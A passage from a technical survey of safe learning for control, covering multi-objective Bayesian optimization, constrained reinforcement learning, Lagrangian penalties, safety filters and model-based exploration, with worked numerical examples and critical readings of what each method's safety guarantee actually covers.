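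In the target task, GoSafeOpt was safe 99.9% of the time and SafeOpt 100%. All of GoSafeOpt's failures occurred in the local stage, where it relies on SafeOpt's confidence bounds and runs each trial to the end. Sukhija and colleagues expect that SafeOpt would have had similar failures if it had started in the second region. A larger β could prevent these failures but would also slow the search.

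## Finding a whole Pareto front with safe trials

SafeOpt and related methods look for one best policy, so someone has to decide before the search how much extra energy use to accept for a faster warm-up. A user who wants to decide later, or to change the decision with the seasons, needs a set of policies spread along the safe Pareto front, which is the Pareto front among safe policies. Finding such a set is riskier than finding one compromise. A search for a balanced heating controller may never test one close to the fastest, but a search for the whole front has to test how fast the controller can get, and high speed often brings a machine close to its limits.

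### Measuring a set of policies with hypervolume

The usual score for a set of policies is its hypervolume, the size of the region of results that the set dominates, measured from a deliberately poor result called the reference point. Three of the invented heating controllers from the first section can serve as an example. A uses 10 kWh per day and warms the room in 90 minutes, B uses 8 kWh and takes 70 minutes, and E uses 12 kWh and takes 60 minutes. The reference point in this example is 16 kWh and 100 minutes.

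B then dominates a rectangle of area (16 − 8) × (100 − 70) = 240. E dominates a rectangle of area 4 × 40 = 160, but 120 of that lies inside B's rectangle, so together they have a hypervolume of 240 + 160 − 120 = 280. A adds nothing because its rectangle lies entirely inside B's. With three objectives, the dominated regions are boxes instead of rectangles.

Expected hypervolume improvement is a formula for choosing the next trial. For each untried setting, it takes the hypervolume that a trial would add and averages it over all the results possible under the Gaussian processes. In the table's simplified version, each setting has one good outcome and otherwise adds nothing.

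| Untried setting | Possible good outcome | Chance | Hypervolume added | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to A | 10 kWh, 88 minutes | nearly certain | 0 | 0 |
| Between B and E | 10 kWh, 62 minutes | 50% | 16 | 8 |
| Very high gains | 13 kWh, 35 minutes | 20% | 75 | 15 |

The formula skips the first setting because a policy that the model confidently predicts to be dominated can't add anything to the Pareto front. This saves trials and avoids the risk that comes with each one.

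But the algorithm runs the setting with very high gains, and the calculation doesn't account for overshoot. In the one-gain system, the formula would also favour gains just beyond the action limit, because their lower state cost adds hypervolume.

Early trials carry a different risk. With few results, large uncertainty raises the expected improvement of most settings, so the first trials can test settings that turn out to be unstable and far from the front.

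Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. If the reference rise time were 65 minutes instead of 100, B would add nothing to the hypervolume. Yang, Katt and Kaski (2026) note in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization via Adaptive ε-Constraints Decomposition* that the computation needed to find hypervolume exactly grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and that maximizing hypervolume concentrates policies on steep parts of the front, leaving gaps on the flat parts.

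Their algorithm instead finds the largest gap and uses it to set a limit on every objective but one. To fill the gap between B and E, for example, it might look for the lowest energy use among settings with a rise time of at most 65 minutes. A trial that misses this limit does no harm, because the limit only steers the search. But the algorithm handles safety limits with the same formula, so its trials can violate those too.

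### Safety as an objective or as a constraint

Treating the safety margin as another objective makes sense when nobody knows where the limit should be. For example, overshoot in a heated room is uncomfortable rather than dangerous, and a Pareto front that includes it shows the owner how much longer the room takes to warm up for each tenth of a degree less overshoot. A fixed limit would hide this trade-off because it treats a policy just inside the limit the same as one far inside. Stenger and colleagues cite a study that treats robustness and performance as separate objectives.

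A Pareto front can also help a search that hasn't found anything safe yet. *Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that learns a model of the machine and tests possible plans in the model before each action, so testing a bad plan does no harm. One of its planners normally builds new plans from those with no predicted violations and adds random ones if there are too few. Another sorts all plans into successive non-dominated fronts by reward and safety cost and builds on the best of these, so it can use the least dangerous plans found so far even if none is safe.

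A constraint is better than a second objective when the limit is known and no gain in performance could justify crossing it. Paolo and colleagues give the example of cooling a room with as little power as possible. Power use is lowest when the room is hottest, so the best value of the objective lies beyond the temperature limit. If temperature were a second objective, the policy with the lowest power use would still be on the Pareto front, however hot the room became.

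Adding an objective also makes the front larger. With overshoot as a third objective, four of the five heating controllers in the first section are Pareto-optimal. C stays on the front although it breaks the limit, and A joins it because it has the lowest overshoot, despite being slower than B and using more energy. The search would use trials on both unsafe policies and needlessly cautious ones. A search can combine the two approaches by imposing the hard limit as a constraint and treating any extra safety margin as an objective.

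Many methods use scalarization, which reduces the objectives to a single number. The simplest version is a weighted sum. For example, the heating engineer could score each policy by its rise time in minutes plus w times its overshoot in degrees, and choose the policy with the lowest score.

| Policy | Rise time (minutes) | Overshoot (°C) | Score with w = 20 | Score with w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
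| B | 70 | 0.6 | 82 | 100 |
| C (unsafe) | 40 | 1.4 | 68 | 110 |
| E | 60 | 0.9 | 78 | 105 |

The score selects C when w = 20, because the faster warm-up outweighs the violation, and B when w = 50. The selection switches at w = 37.5, but the engineer can calculate that number only after running C. Even w = 50 doesn't prevent violations in general, because an untried policy with a rise time of 20 minutes and an overshoot of 1.5 °C would score 95 and beat B.

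During training, the Lagrangian method raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers the weight while the policy is below it. This can find a suitable weight for the final policy, but a policy has to break the limit before the method corrects a weight that is too low.

### COMBOO and optimistic limits

Standard software for multi-objective Bayesian optimization usually weights a setting's expected improvement by its probability of satisfying the constraints, according to Yang and colleagues. As with predicted crashes, a large enough expected improvement can then outweigh a high risk of violating the constraints.

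Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation*, propose an algorithm with theoretical guarantees, called COMBOO. It fits a Gaussian process to every objective and every safety margin, and considers a setting only if

μ + b·σ ≥ 0

for each margin, where μ is the predicted margin, σ its uncertainty and b the width of the confidence bounds. SafeOpt's check has a minus sign in the same place. With b = 2, a setting with a predicted margin of −0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2 passes COMBOO's check, because its margin might be as high as 0.3. SafeOpt would reject it, because its margin might be as low as −0.5.

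COMBOO draws a random direction from the reference point into the region of better results. Among the settings that pass, it then runs the one whose optimistic predictions reach farthest in that direction. The average of a suitable power of this distance over all directions is proportional to the hypervolume, so COMBOO can spread its trials along the front by drawing random directions, without computing the hypervolume.

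COMBOO guarantees with high probability that the total violation over T trials grows no faster than √(γ·T·ln T), where γ measures how much the trials can reveal about the functions. If γ and the logarithm stayed constant, four times as many trials would double this bound. The average violation per trial therefore shrinks for sufficiently smooth functions, but the total can keep rising, and the bound allows a large violation in the first trial. COMBOO also reports that no setting satisfies the constraints when even the optimistic margins are negative everywhere.

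Their experiments show that optimism can lead to more violations. In one, the algorithms searched a data set of 906 molecules for drug candidates, with three objectives and a minimum value for each. COMBOO increased the hypervolume faster than MESMOC, a more pessimistic competitor, but COMBOO's total violation kept rising while MESMOC's stayed near zero. On a toy problem with two objectives, COMBOO concentrated its trials on the permitted part of the front, whereas a hypervolume method without constraints spent many trials far from the front. All of these tests ran on formulas or existing data, where a violation does no harm.

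COMBOO therefore suits trials whose failures do little harm. If every trial has to be safe, an engineer could still search for a front but replace COMBOO's optimistic constraint check with the pessimistic one of Berkenkamp and colleagues, then choose among the settings that pass by expected hypervolume improvement. Some trials would still have to test expanders, the settings that could enlarge the safe set, because hypervolume alone gives no reason to test a dominated policy at the edge of that set. Safety would also depend on the same uncertain confidence bounds as in SafeOpt.

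### One neural network for every preference

Reinforcement learning can produce a whole front by training one policy that takes the user's preference as an extra input. The user can then switch from fast to economical behavior by changing that input. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) train such a policy with the CoMOGA algorithm.

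Optimizing a weighted sum of objectives can get stuck when one objective has a much steeper slope than another, because each update then follows the steeper one and may worsen the other. CoMOGA looks for the smallest change to the network that improves every objective by at least an amount proportional to its weight and keeps the predicted safety costs below their limits. It uses linear approximations of the objectives and costs, so it allows only small changes.

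If the current policy exceeds a safety limit, CoMOGA's next update leaves out the objectives and only reduces the safety costs. CoMOGA aims for a safe final policy but doesn't protect every trial, because this recovery step starts only after the algorithm finds a violation in the data, and the limits apply to expected total costs.

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA in simulation on two-legged and four-legged robots. The robots had to follow speed commands using little energy while staying within limits on balance, body height and step timing. CoMOGA reached the highest hypervolume on both robots and satisfied all the constraints. When the researchers replaced its constraint handling with the Lagrangian method, the safety costs became unstable during training. They acknowledge that CoMOGA may cover only a narrow part of the front, because it never worsens one objective to improve another.

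### "Safe" in a chemical reactor study

The word "safe" in a study's title does not always mean that each trial is guaranteed to be safe. Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni (2025) describe their method as safe in *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*. They tune a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, applies the first action and then plans again. They test the method on a simulated chemical reactor with limits on volume, concentration and temperature.

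The method uses expected hypervolume improvement with four objectives. The first is the operating cost, and the second is the size of that cost's slope, which should be zero at the best setting. The third penalizes increases in the controller's predicted future cost from one episode to the next. The fourth, meant to provide stability, adds up the increases in this predicted cost within an episode, since in a stable system the cost should fall as the state approaches its target.

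So stability is an objective here, and a policy that does badly on it can still be Pareto-optimal if it does well on another. The algorithm also learns the stability value only after the episode. The limits on the reactor's state are soft, so the controller may plan to exceed them at a high penalty (a weight of 100,000). Only the limits on the two flow rates are hard.

In the simulation, tuning lasted 600 episodes of three minutes each, or 30 hours of reactor operation. The method quickly approached the best possible cost, while a reinforcement learning method without Bayesian optimization took about 350 episodes. The tuned controller also tracked its targets within the limits, but a real reactor would need separate protection during the 600 tuning episodes.

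### CSTRL and its promise of zero violations

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues aim to keep policies safe during the search as well as at the end. Their algorithm, CSTRL, finds a safe Pareto-optimal policy for a given preference and guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every policy it executes is safe. What this guarantee means for a real machine depends on how they define an executed policy.

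CSTRL assumes that the machine has a finite number of states and that the policy chooses from a finite number of actions. Each episode has H steps. The rewards, safety costs and probabilities of moving from one state to another are unknown, so CSTRL estimates them by counting what happened after each action in each state. The safety limits apply to expected costs, either over the whole episode or at a single step.

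The learner also has to know a strictly safe policy, which stays below every limit by a margin, and that policy's expected costs. For a self-driving car, the policy might be a slow controller based on simple rules.

CSTRL combines the objectives with Tchebycheff scalarization because a weighted sum can miss policies on the Pareto front. Suppose three policies have costs of (1, 9), (6, 6) and (9, 1). None dominates another, but a weighted sum never selects the middle one, because for any weights that add up to 1 the middle policy scores 6 and at least one of the others scores 5 or less. Tchebycheff scalarization scores each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value of each objective, which is 1 for both costs here, and selects the policy with the lowest score. With equal weights of 0.5, it selects the middle policy, which scores 2.5, while the other two score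 4.

CSTRL uses a smooth version,

μ·ln Σ exp(λᵢ·(shortfallᵢ + ι)/μ),

where λᵢ is the weight of objective i, ι is a small positive constant and μ now sets the amount of smoothing. With μ = 1 and ι close to zero, the scores are about 4.02, 3.19 and 4.02, so the ranking stays the same. The researchers prove that, with positive weights, this formula can reach every point on the safe Pareto front and that each choice of weights leads to exactly one point. The proof relies on policies that may choose actions at random.

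The shortfalls are measured from the best safe value of each objective, which is also unknown, so CSTRL runs an additional search for each objective. With two objectives, each episode consists of three runs on the machine, and the safety guarantee covers all three.

To encourage exploration when proposing a new policy, CSTRL adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried. It also uses optimistic cost estimates at this stage, so that the limits don't exclude good policies too early. Before running this candidate policy, it calculates a pessimistic bound U on the candidate's cost. The bound adds an allowance for uncertainty to every estimated cost and assumes the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data.

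If U is above the limit τ, CSTRL decides at random before the run whether to use the candidate or the known safe policy. It selects the safe policy, whose cost is γ, with probability

ψ = (U − τ) / (U − γ).

Suppose an episode has 20 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the limit is 10, and the safe policy has a cost of 4. For a candidate with U = 16, ψ is 6/12, or 0.5. The expected cost over both possibilities is then at most 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10, which meets the limit.

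The theorem treats this random choice as part of the executed policy. But if the candidate is chosen, the machine follows it for the whole episode, and its expected cost may be as high as 16. In the first episode, the candidate chooses every action uniformly at random. Its cost could be as high as 20, so ψ is 10/16, and the machine has a 37.5% chance of acting randomly for the whole episode. This counts as zero violation because the average cost stays within the limit. If a single bad run could break the machine, the guarantee offers less protection than its name suggests.

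The learner may also need the random choice for a long time. Suppose there are 100 states, five actions, two objectives and one constraint, and δ is 0.05. If 10,000 episodes spread their visits evenly, the learner sees each combination of step, state and action about 20 times. The allowance for uncertainty is still 0.77 per step, or more than 15 over the episode, so the bound exceeds the limit of 10 even if every measured cost is zero. In practice, visits would concentrate on fewer combinations, whose bounds would improve sooner.

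An engineer could make the rule stricter by running a candidate only if U itself is within the limit. The machine would then run only the safe policy at first, and the proof that CSTRL finds a good policy would no longer apply.

### Error rates and weaker assumptions

CSTRL returns a single policy based on the average of all the policies it has executed. With high probability, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes. Apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the bound on the error is

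φ·H³·S^(3/2)·√(A/T),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and φ is the square of the largest possible cost divided by the safe policy's margin. In the example, φ is (20/6)², or about 11. If the safe policy had a cost of 9 instead of 4, φ would be 400, and the same bound would require about 1,300 times as many episodes. A starting policy with a large margin is therefore valuable even if it performs badly.

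For the example with 10,000 episodes, the expression is about two million, although the error can't exceed 20. Reducing the expression to 1 would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ episodes. Worst-case bounds like this are often far too pessimistic, but Li, Shu and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence of how many episodes CSTRL needs in practice.

Calculating the returned policy exactly also requires the true transition probabilities, which the learner can only estimate. A user can avoid this calculation by picking one of the executed policies at random before each run, which gives the same results on average.

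CSTRL has to start again for every new preference. A second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores once without a preference, rewarding visits to state-action pairs it has little data on. It then uses the stored data to compute a policy for any preference in K planning steps. With two objectives, five preferences would take 15 runs per episode with CSTRL but only one with PF-CSTRL. However, PF-CSTRL's bound grows faster with the size of the problem, with H⁴·S² in place of H³·S^(3/2), and has an extra term that shrinks with 1/√K. The safety guarantee is the same, including the random choice.

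If the safe policy is known but its costs aren't, both algorithms can first run it repeatedly until its margin is clearly larger than the statistical error. In the example, this takes at most about 1,200 episodes and preserves the guarantee of zero violation. If no safe policy is known, the algorithms have to find one by trial and error. The total violation then stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the search but may be very large. The proof requires on the order of (H⁴·S²·A + n·d²)/ρ² episodes, where n is the number of constraints, d the largest possible cost and ρ the largest margin that any policy achieves. With a margin of 6, this is about 220 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

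The restriction to finite states and actions is just as serious for real machines. A cart with a balancing pole has four continuous state variables, and dividing each into 20 intervals gives 160,000 states. With five actions and 50 control steps per second, a 30-second trial has 1.2 billion combinations of step, state and action to learn about. The intervals also introduce an error that the proof doesn't cover, because two pole angles in the same interval may lead to different next states. CSTRL is better suited to problems that have few states and actions to begin with, such as switching a machine among a few operating modes.

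### Building a front from old data

MAPEX, a method from *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026), creates policies that compromise between objectives without collecting more training data. For each objective, it needs a policy already trained to do well on that objective and the actions recorded during that training. It also needs critics, which are models that predict how an action will affect each objective.

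MAPEX finds a large gap between neighbouring policies on the current front and derives weights from the midpoint of the gap. It mixes the specialists' recorded data in proportion to these weights and trains a new policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more importance to actions that the critics rate highly for this compromise. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for energy, and an action improves speed by 2 but worsens energy by 1. Its combined advantage is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. In one of the study's settings, the importance of each action is exp(advantage/0.5), so an action with a combined advantage of −0.2 would count less than a third as much as the first.

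On a simulated hopping robot, MAPEX needed about 100 additional samples to reach certain hypervolume levels, while another method that started from the same specialists needed about 100,000. MAPEX therefore used 0.1% as many samples, although the paper's summary gives 0.001%. When the researchers counted the specialists' training and gave all methods the same total number of samples, MAPEX had the lowest average hypervolume of three methods on three of five tasks and the highest on none. It is therefore most useful when the specialists already exist.

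The sample counts also leave out the episodes MAPEX needs to measure each new policy and place it on the front. The study used five episodes per policy, so the 1,200 iterations listed in its settings would require about 6,000 runs of untried policies on a real machine. An engineer could reduce this number by creating only a few compromise policies or by measuring them in a simulator first.

MAPEX has no safety constraints, and combining two safe policies doesn't necessarily produce another safe one. Before the main training, MAPEX trains each new policy to copy the average of its parents' actions. If one parent steers a robot around the left side of a post and the other around the right, the average action may steer it straight into the post. Thakar and colleagues warn that compromises between very different behaviours, such as walking and crawling, may perform poorly.

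Stored data can still help with safety if they include the constrained quantities. In the study, critics trained afterwards on stored data worked about as well as those trained alongside the specialists. A critic for the safety cost might be trained the same way and used to reject dangerous compromises before they run. Its predictions would be least reliable for actions that the specialists never took, so a compromise that passes should still count as untried on its first run on the machine.

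## Preventing violations while a policy is running

SafeOpt and similar methods determine which policies a machine may run by mapping the safe set over a handful of parameters. A neural network can have hundreds of thousands of parameters, too many to map its safe set in a practical number of trials. For policies this large, engineers either train the network with a penalty for unsafe behaviour or control the machine's actions at each time step.

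### Training with a penalty

Penalty methods usually treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step, the system is in some state, the policy chooses an action, and the probabilities of the possible next states depend only on that state and action. Each step also brings a reward and a cost. "Cost" in this section means a measure of unsafe behaviour, such as 1 for every collision, and higher rewards are better. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to

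maximise J(π) while keeping C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. CSTRL solves such problems when there are finitely many states and actions. The Lagrangian method also works with neural networks, because it turns the constraint into a penalty and maximises

J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d).

The penalty weight λ changes during training. After measuring the cost of the current policy, the algorithm sets

new λ = max(0, old λ + α·(measured cost − d)),

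where α is a step size. The weight often starts at zero, as in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026).

In an invented example of this effect, a policy has one parameter, the speed v of a robot arm. The reward is 20v − v², and the cost is v, with a limit of 4. The correct weight λ is 12, because that is the reward's slope at v = 4. After each trial, the algorithm updates λ with α = 0.5, then changes v by 0.1 times the slope of the penalised reward, 20 − 2v − λ.

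| Trial | Cost (limit 4) | Weight after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| 17 | 4.2 | 14.2 |
| 23 | 3.4 | 13.0 |

The arm starts well within the limit and first exceeds it in trial 3. By then the weight has hardly begun to grow, so the arm keeps getting faster until trial 8. It stays over the limit for 15 trials in a row. The weight then overshoots, which makes the arm slower than it needs to be. In deep reinforcement learning, each update usually requires a batch of trials to estimate the expected cost. With 20 trials per batch, the machine would run unsafe policies 300 times.

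Starting with the correct weight doesn't prevent violations. If λ starts at 12, it falls during the first trials because the arm is still below the limit, and the arm exceeds the limit from trial 6 onwards, with a peak cost of 5.1.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that proofs of convergence rely on the weight changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. They also recognise the update rule as integral control, like the integral gain in the heating controller. Integral control responds to accumulated error, so it reacts late and tends to oscillate. To correct this, they add terms for the current excess and for how fast the cost is changing. In the robot-arm example, adding twice the current excess to the weight lowers the peak cost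 from 7.2 to 6.2. On a simulated walking robot, their method damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a running estimate of the disturbances that drive the cost up or down. On simulated benchmarks, this reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. But the method starts with a looser limit, equal to the current policy's cost, and tightens it gradually, so it allows violations early in training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate weight for each state and adds a penalty on the square of the violation. The penalty takes effect immediately, while the weights are still adjusting.

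The same early violations appear in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024). At first, the policy tracked power demand closely but exceeded the temperature limits, and it stayed within them only after the weights had grown. This kind of training should therefore be done in a simulator or on a machine with separate protection.

### How a safety filter works

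A safety filter checks each action the policy chooses before the machine carries it out, and replaces any action it can't show to be safe. The trial can then continue, whereas a safety stop would end it. A filter also doesn't require restricting the policy class.

A filter has to check that the next state is within the limits and that the system can stay within them afterwards. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 100 km/h hasn't hit it yet, but can no longer avoid doing so. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) describe the states a filter has to keep the system in as the viability kernel, the largest set in which every state has an action that keeps the system in the set. From any state outside it, the system will eventually fail, whatever the policy does.

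For example, the one-gain system, x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), might have a weaker actuator than before that can deliver only actions between −0.2 and 0.2, while the state must still stay between −1.5 and 1.5. At x = 1.1, even the strongest correction lets the state move outwards to 1.12. If that correction is repeated at every step, the state still passes 1.5 at the ninth step. At x = 1, the strongest correction just holds the state in place. The viability kernel therefore runs only from −1 to 1.

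Suppose the state is 0.9. The filter works through four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action, here −0.05.
2. The filter uses a model to predict the next state, which is 1.2 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 1.03.
3. It tests whether the system could stay within its limits from there. The predicted state is well below 1.5 but outside the viability kernel, so the action fails.
4. It replaces the action with the closest one that passes. This is −0.08, which leads to a state of exactly 1.

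At the next step, only the full correction of −0.2 passes. The filter let the policy reach the edge of the kernel, where any further disturbance would push the state out, so practical filters keep an extra margin.

Filters differ mainly in how they carry out the third step. Some check whether the predicted state lies in a precomputed forward invariant set. Others simulate a backup policy from the predicted state, or plan several steps ahead and require the plan to end in a safe state. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter that uses a neural network to assess safety. If the proposed action fails the check, the filter searches for a nearby action that passes. If it finds none within a fixed number of search steps, it uses a learned fallback policy. Such a filter can handle complicated robots, but the reliability of its checks depends on how well the network was trained.

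Learning the test from data on the real machine usually involves some failures. However, Massiani and colleagues prove that the test doesn't have to be correct everywhere. It must accept the safe action closest to the policy's proposal and reject any unsafe action that is at least as close. In the example, the filter has to reject unsafe actions between −0.08 and −0.02. If it wrongly accepted an action of 0.2, the error would have no effect, because the filter would never choose an action so far from the proposal.

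They tested this on a simulated hovering vehicle with one state variable. In 20 short episodes totaling 196 samples, the vehicle failed four times, last in episode 15. The resulting actions differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the action range on average, even though the learned test wrongly excluded 43% of the safe state-action pairs. This tolerance for errors depends on the policy staying the same. If a learning algorithm keeps changing the policy, the filter must classify different actions correctly, and errors that were harmless before may start to matter.

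### When no action passes

A filter that allows for model errors can accept fewer actions. In the example, suppose the true next state may differ from the prediction by up to 0.05. The largest set in which the filter can then guarantee to keep the state runs only from −0.75 to 0.75. At x = 0.9, even the full correction leads to a state between 0.83 and 0.93, outside this set, so no action passes.

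If no action passes, the filter must hand over to a backup controller, stop the machine if stopping is safe, or apply the action with the best predicted outcome. Many filters instead assume that the model is always accurate enough for some action to pass, which is least likely to be true at the start of learning.

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use this moment to collect data. Their method needs no backup controller and can start without a model of how the actions affect the system. The engineer supplies a control barrier function h, which measures the safety margin of a state and is zero or positive within the safe set. For a car following another, they use

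h = distance − 1.8·speed.

In a standard filter of this type, h may decrease, but only slowly when it is small. The condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −a(h),

where a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0. With a(h) = 0.5·h, for example, a margin of 14 may shrink by at most 7 per second, and a margin of 2 by at most 1 per second.

Since the system is unknown, a Gaussian process predicts a range for the rate of change of h under each action. The filter accepts an action only if the lowest plausible rate is at least −a(h) + ε/2, where the constant ε adds a safety margin. If no action meets this condition, the algorithm applies the action with the highest plausible rate for a short time Δt, measures how the state changes, updates the model and checks again.

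Suppose the lowest plausible rate has to be at least −0.5. The model predicts a rate between −1.4 and 0.2 for full braking, and between −0.7 and −0.1 for gentle braking. Neither action meets the requirement, so the algorithm tries full braking, which has the higher upper limit. If full braking works, the car becomes safer, and if it doesn't, the measurement shows that the model's upper limit was too high and narrows the range. Bandit algorithms choose between uncertain options in the same way, but for reward instead of safety.

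Capone and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never leaves the safe set and the algorithm stops exploring after a finite number N of measurements. The proof requires the following:

- In every state, some action gives the true system a rate of at least −a(h) + ε.
- The trial starts well inside the safe set, with a(h) of at least ε.
- The engineer has valid bounds on how fast the state can move and on how quickly h and a can change.
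- The engineer has a bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, and very large measurement errors are extremely rare.
- The measurements come quickly enough.

The last condition limits the time Δt between measurements. While no action passes, a(h) can fall from ε/2 to zero no faster than some constant rate L, so the algorithm has at least ε/(2L) seconds before the system leaves the safe set. It has to take N measurements in that time, so Δt can be at most about ε/(2·L·N). The printed theorem reverses this inequality and would require a long interval, but the explanation and the proof both require a short one. With ε = 1, L = 10 and N = 100, the machine would have to take a measurement every half millisecond.

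The required sampling rate rises steeply as the reserve ε shrinks. Apart from slowly changing terms, the number of measurements N grows in proportion to 1/ε². If ε is halved, the algorithm needs four times as many measurements in half the time, so it has to sample eight times as fast.

Both experiments were simulations. In the first, a car had to keep its distance from the vehicle in front for 100 seconds, and in the second, a quadrotor had to stay above the ground and within a region for 50 seconds. With a measurement every 0.00001 seconds, the car and the quadrotor both stayed safe in the runs shown. The filter often had no acceptable action at first, but became usable after about six seconds for the car and two for the quadrotor. In 100 more simulations of each system from different starting states, the method failed less often than random exploratory actions, though both approaches failed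 at low sampling rates.

These conditions are far from those of a real drone. Few machines can measure their own acceleration and update a Gaussian process 100,000 times per second. The simulated quadrotor could also command a thrust acceleration of up to 15,000, compared with 9.81 for gravity in the same units, so it had far more power to recover than a real one would. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that an engineer without a backup controller has to provide fast measurements, slow motion and plenty of spare control power.

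### ActSafe: exploring with a learned model

A safety filter helps prevent a policy from violating constraints but doesn't determine what the machine should learn. The ActSafe algorithm (As, Sukhija et al., 2025) plans its exploration to keep expanding the set of policies it can treat as safe.

SafeOpt models the safety margin as a function of the policy's parameters, whereas ActSafe models how the machine's state changes. A 1,000-step trial gives 1,000 examples of these changes, and each is informative about every policy that visits similar states. The number of parameters in the policy therefore matters much less, and the larger experiments used policies with 750,000 parameters.

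The model's prediction of the next state is uncertain, so a set of models is plausible. ActSafe is pessimistic about the constraint, so it runs a policy only if the expected total cost is within the limit under every plausible model. It is optimistic about learning, so among the permitted policies it picks the one that could take the machine through the most uncertain states under at least one plausible model.

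For example, suppose the cost limit is 5. Policy P has a predicted cost between 1 and 2 and would pass through states that the model already predicts well. Policy Q has a predicted cost between 2 and 4.5 and would visit less familiar states. Policy R would give the most information, but its cost could be anywhere from 3 to 8. ActSafe runs Q because it is the more informative of the two policies whose highest predicted cost is below the limit. The new data might narrow the range for R to between 3 and 4.8, so that R could be run in the next trial. After a fixed number of trials, ActSafe starts choosing policies for their expected reward instead of their uncertainty, still under the pessimistic constraint.

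As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limit, and that it eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach from the starting policies. The guarantee covers the expected total cost, so a single trial may still exceed the limit. It also assumes at least one safe starting policy, normally distributed noise and a known bound on the RKHS norm. The proof requires a number of trials that grows with at least the sixth power of the trial's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of trials by at least 64.

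All of the experiments were simulations. The version of ActSafe closest to the theory used Gaussian processes to control a pendulum, with a limit on its angular velocity, and a pole on a cart, with a limit on the cart's position. Over ten trials, it violated neither limit. A version without pessimism and OPAX, an exploration algorithm without constraints, both violated the limits. They also achieved higher rewards afterwards, so ActSafe's caution reduced its performance somewhat.

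For robots that steer by camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used the disagreement between them as the measure of uncertainty. The theorem doesn't cover this version, which also started with a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 full trials) in which violations weren't counted. They justify the warm-up as data collection under supervision, since a network with random weights can't predict what is safe. A real robot would need a separate safeguard during those trials.

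After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three other algorithms on three navigation tasks, where the limit was a total cost of 25 per trial. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method. When rewards were so rare that they gave the robot no guidance towards its goal, ActSafe clearly outperformed a version that pursued only the reward. It broke the limit once, on one of the three tasks.

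ActSafe keeps its policies within the limit with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the predicted cost approaches the limit. With a Lagrangian method instead and the same warm-up data, the algorithm failed to satisfy the constraints throughout learning. The barrier takes effect before the policy reaches the limit, whereas a Lagrangian weight grows only after the policy has passed it. The barrier version had slightly lower rewards.

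Constraints can also speed up exploration. On a harder version of the cart-and-pole task, ActSafe learned to swing the pole up after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX could also explore unsafe states, and it spent part of its time on behaviour irrelevant to the task.

### Plans that return to a safe set

Each ActSafe trial starts from the same state, so someone has to reset the machine between trials. A car on a racetrack or a drone in the air often can't go back to the start. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents the SageDynX algorithm, which learns during a single continuous run. It enforces limits on the state and the action at every step instead of limiting an expected total.

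The engineer first provides a small safe set, such as the states in which a drone hovers almost motionless, and a controller that keeps the machine there. SageDynX lets the machine leave this set only with a plan that, under all plausible models, meets every limit and ends back in the set. In practice, the machine rarely completes the return, because after collecting some data, the algorithm makes a new plan from the current state. This plan must also end in the safe set. If the algorithm can't find a better plan, the machine can still follow the previous one back to the safe set.

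To learn something, the plan also has to reach an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. If the real machine reaches that state, it collects data there. If it ends up somewhere else because the model was inaccurate along the way, the measurements are still useful because they show where the model was wrong.

SageDynX compares the best reward that any plausible model allows with the reward it can already guarantee, and stops exploring once the two are close. For example, if a car's current racing line is provably within a small tolerance of the best, SageDynX can stop without learning how the car behaves in reverse.

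Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine always stays within its limits and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. Besides a bound on the RKHS norm, they assume that the noise never exceeds a known size, that the machine can move between any two states in the safe set, and that the model is already accurate inside that set.

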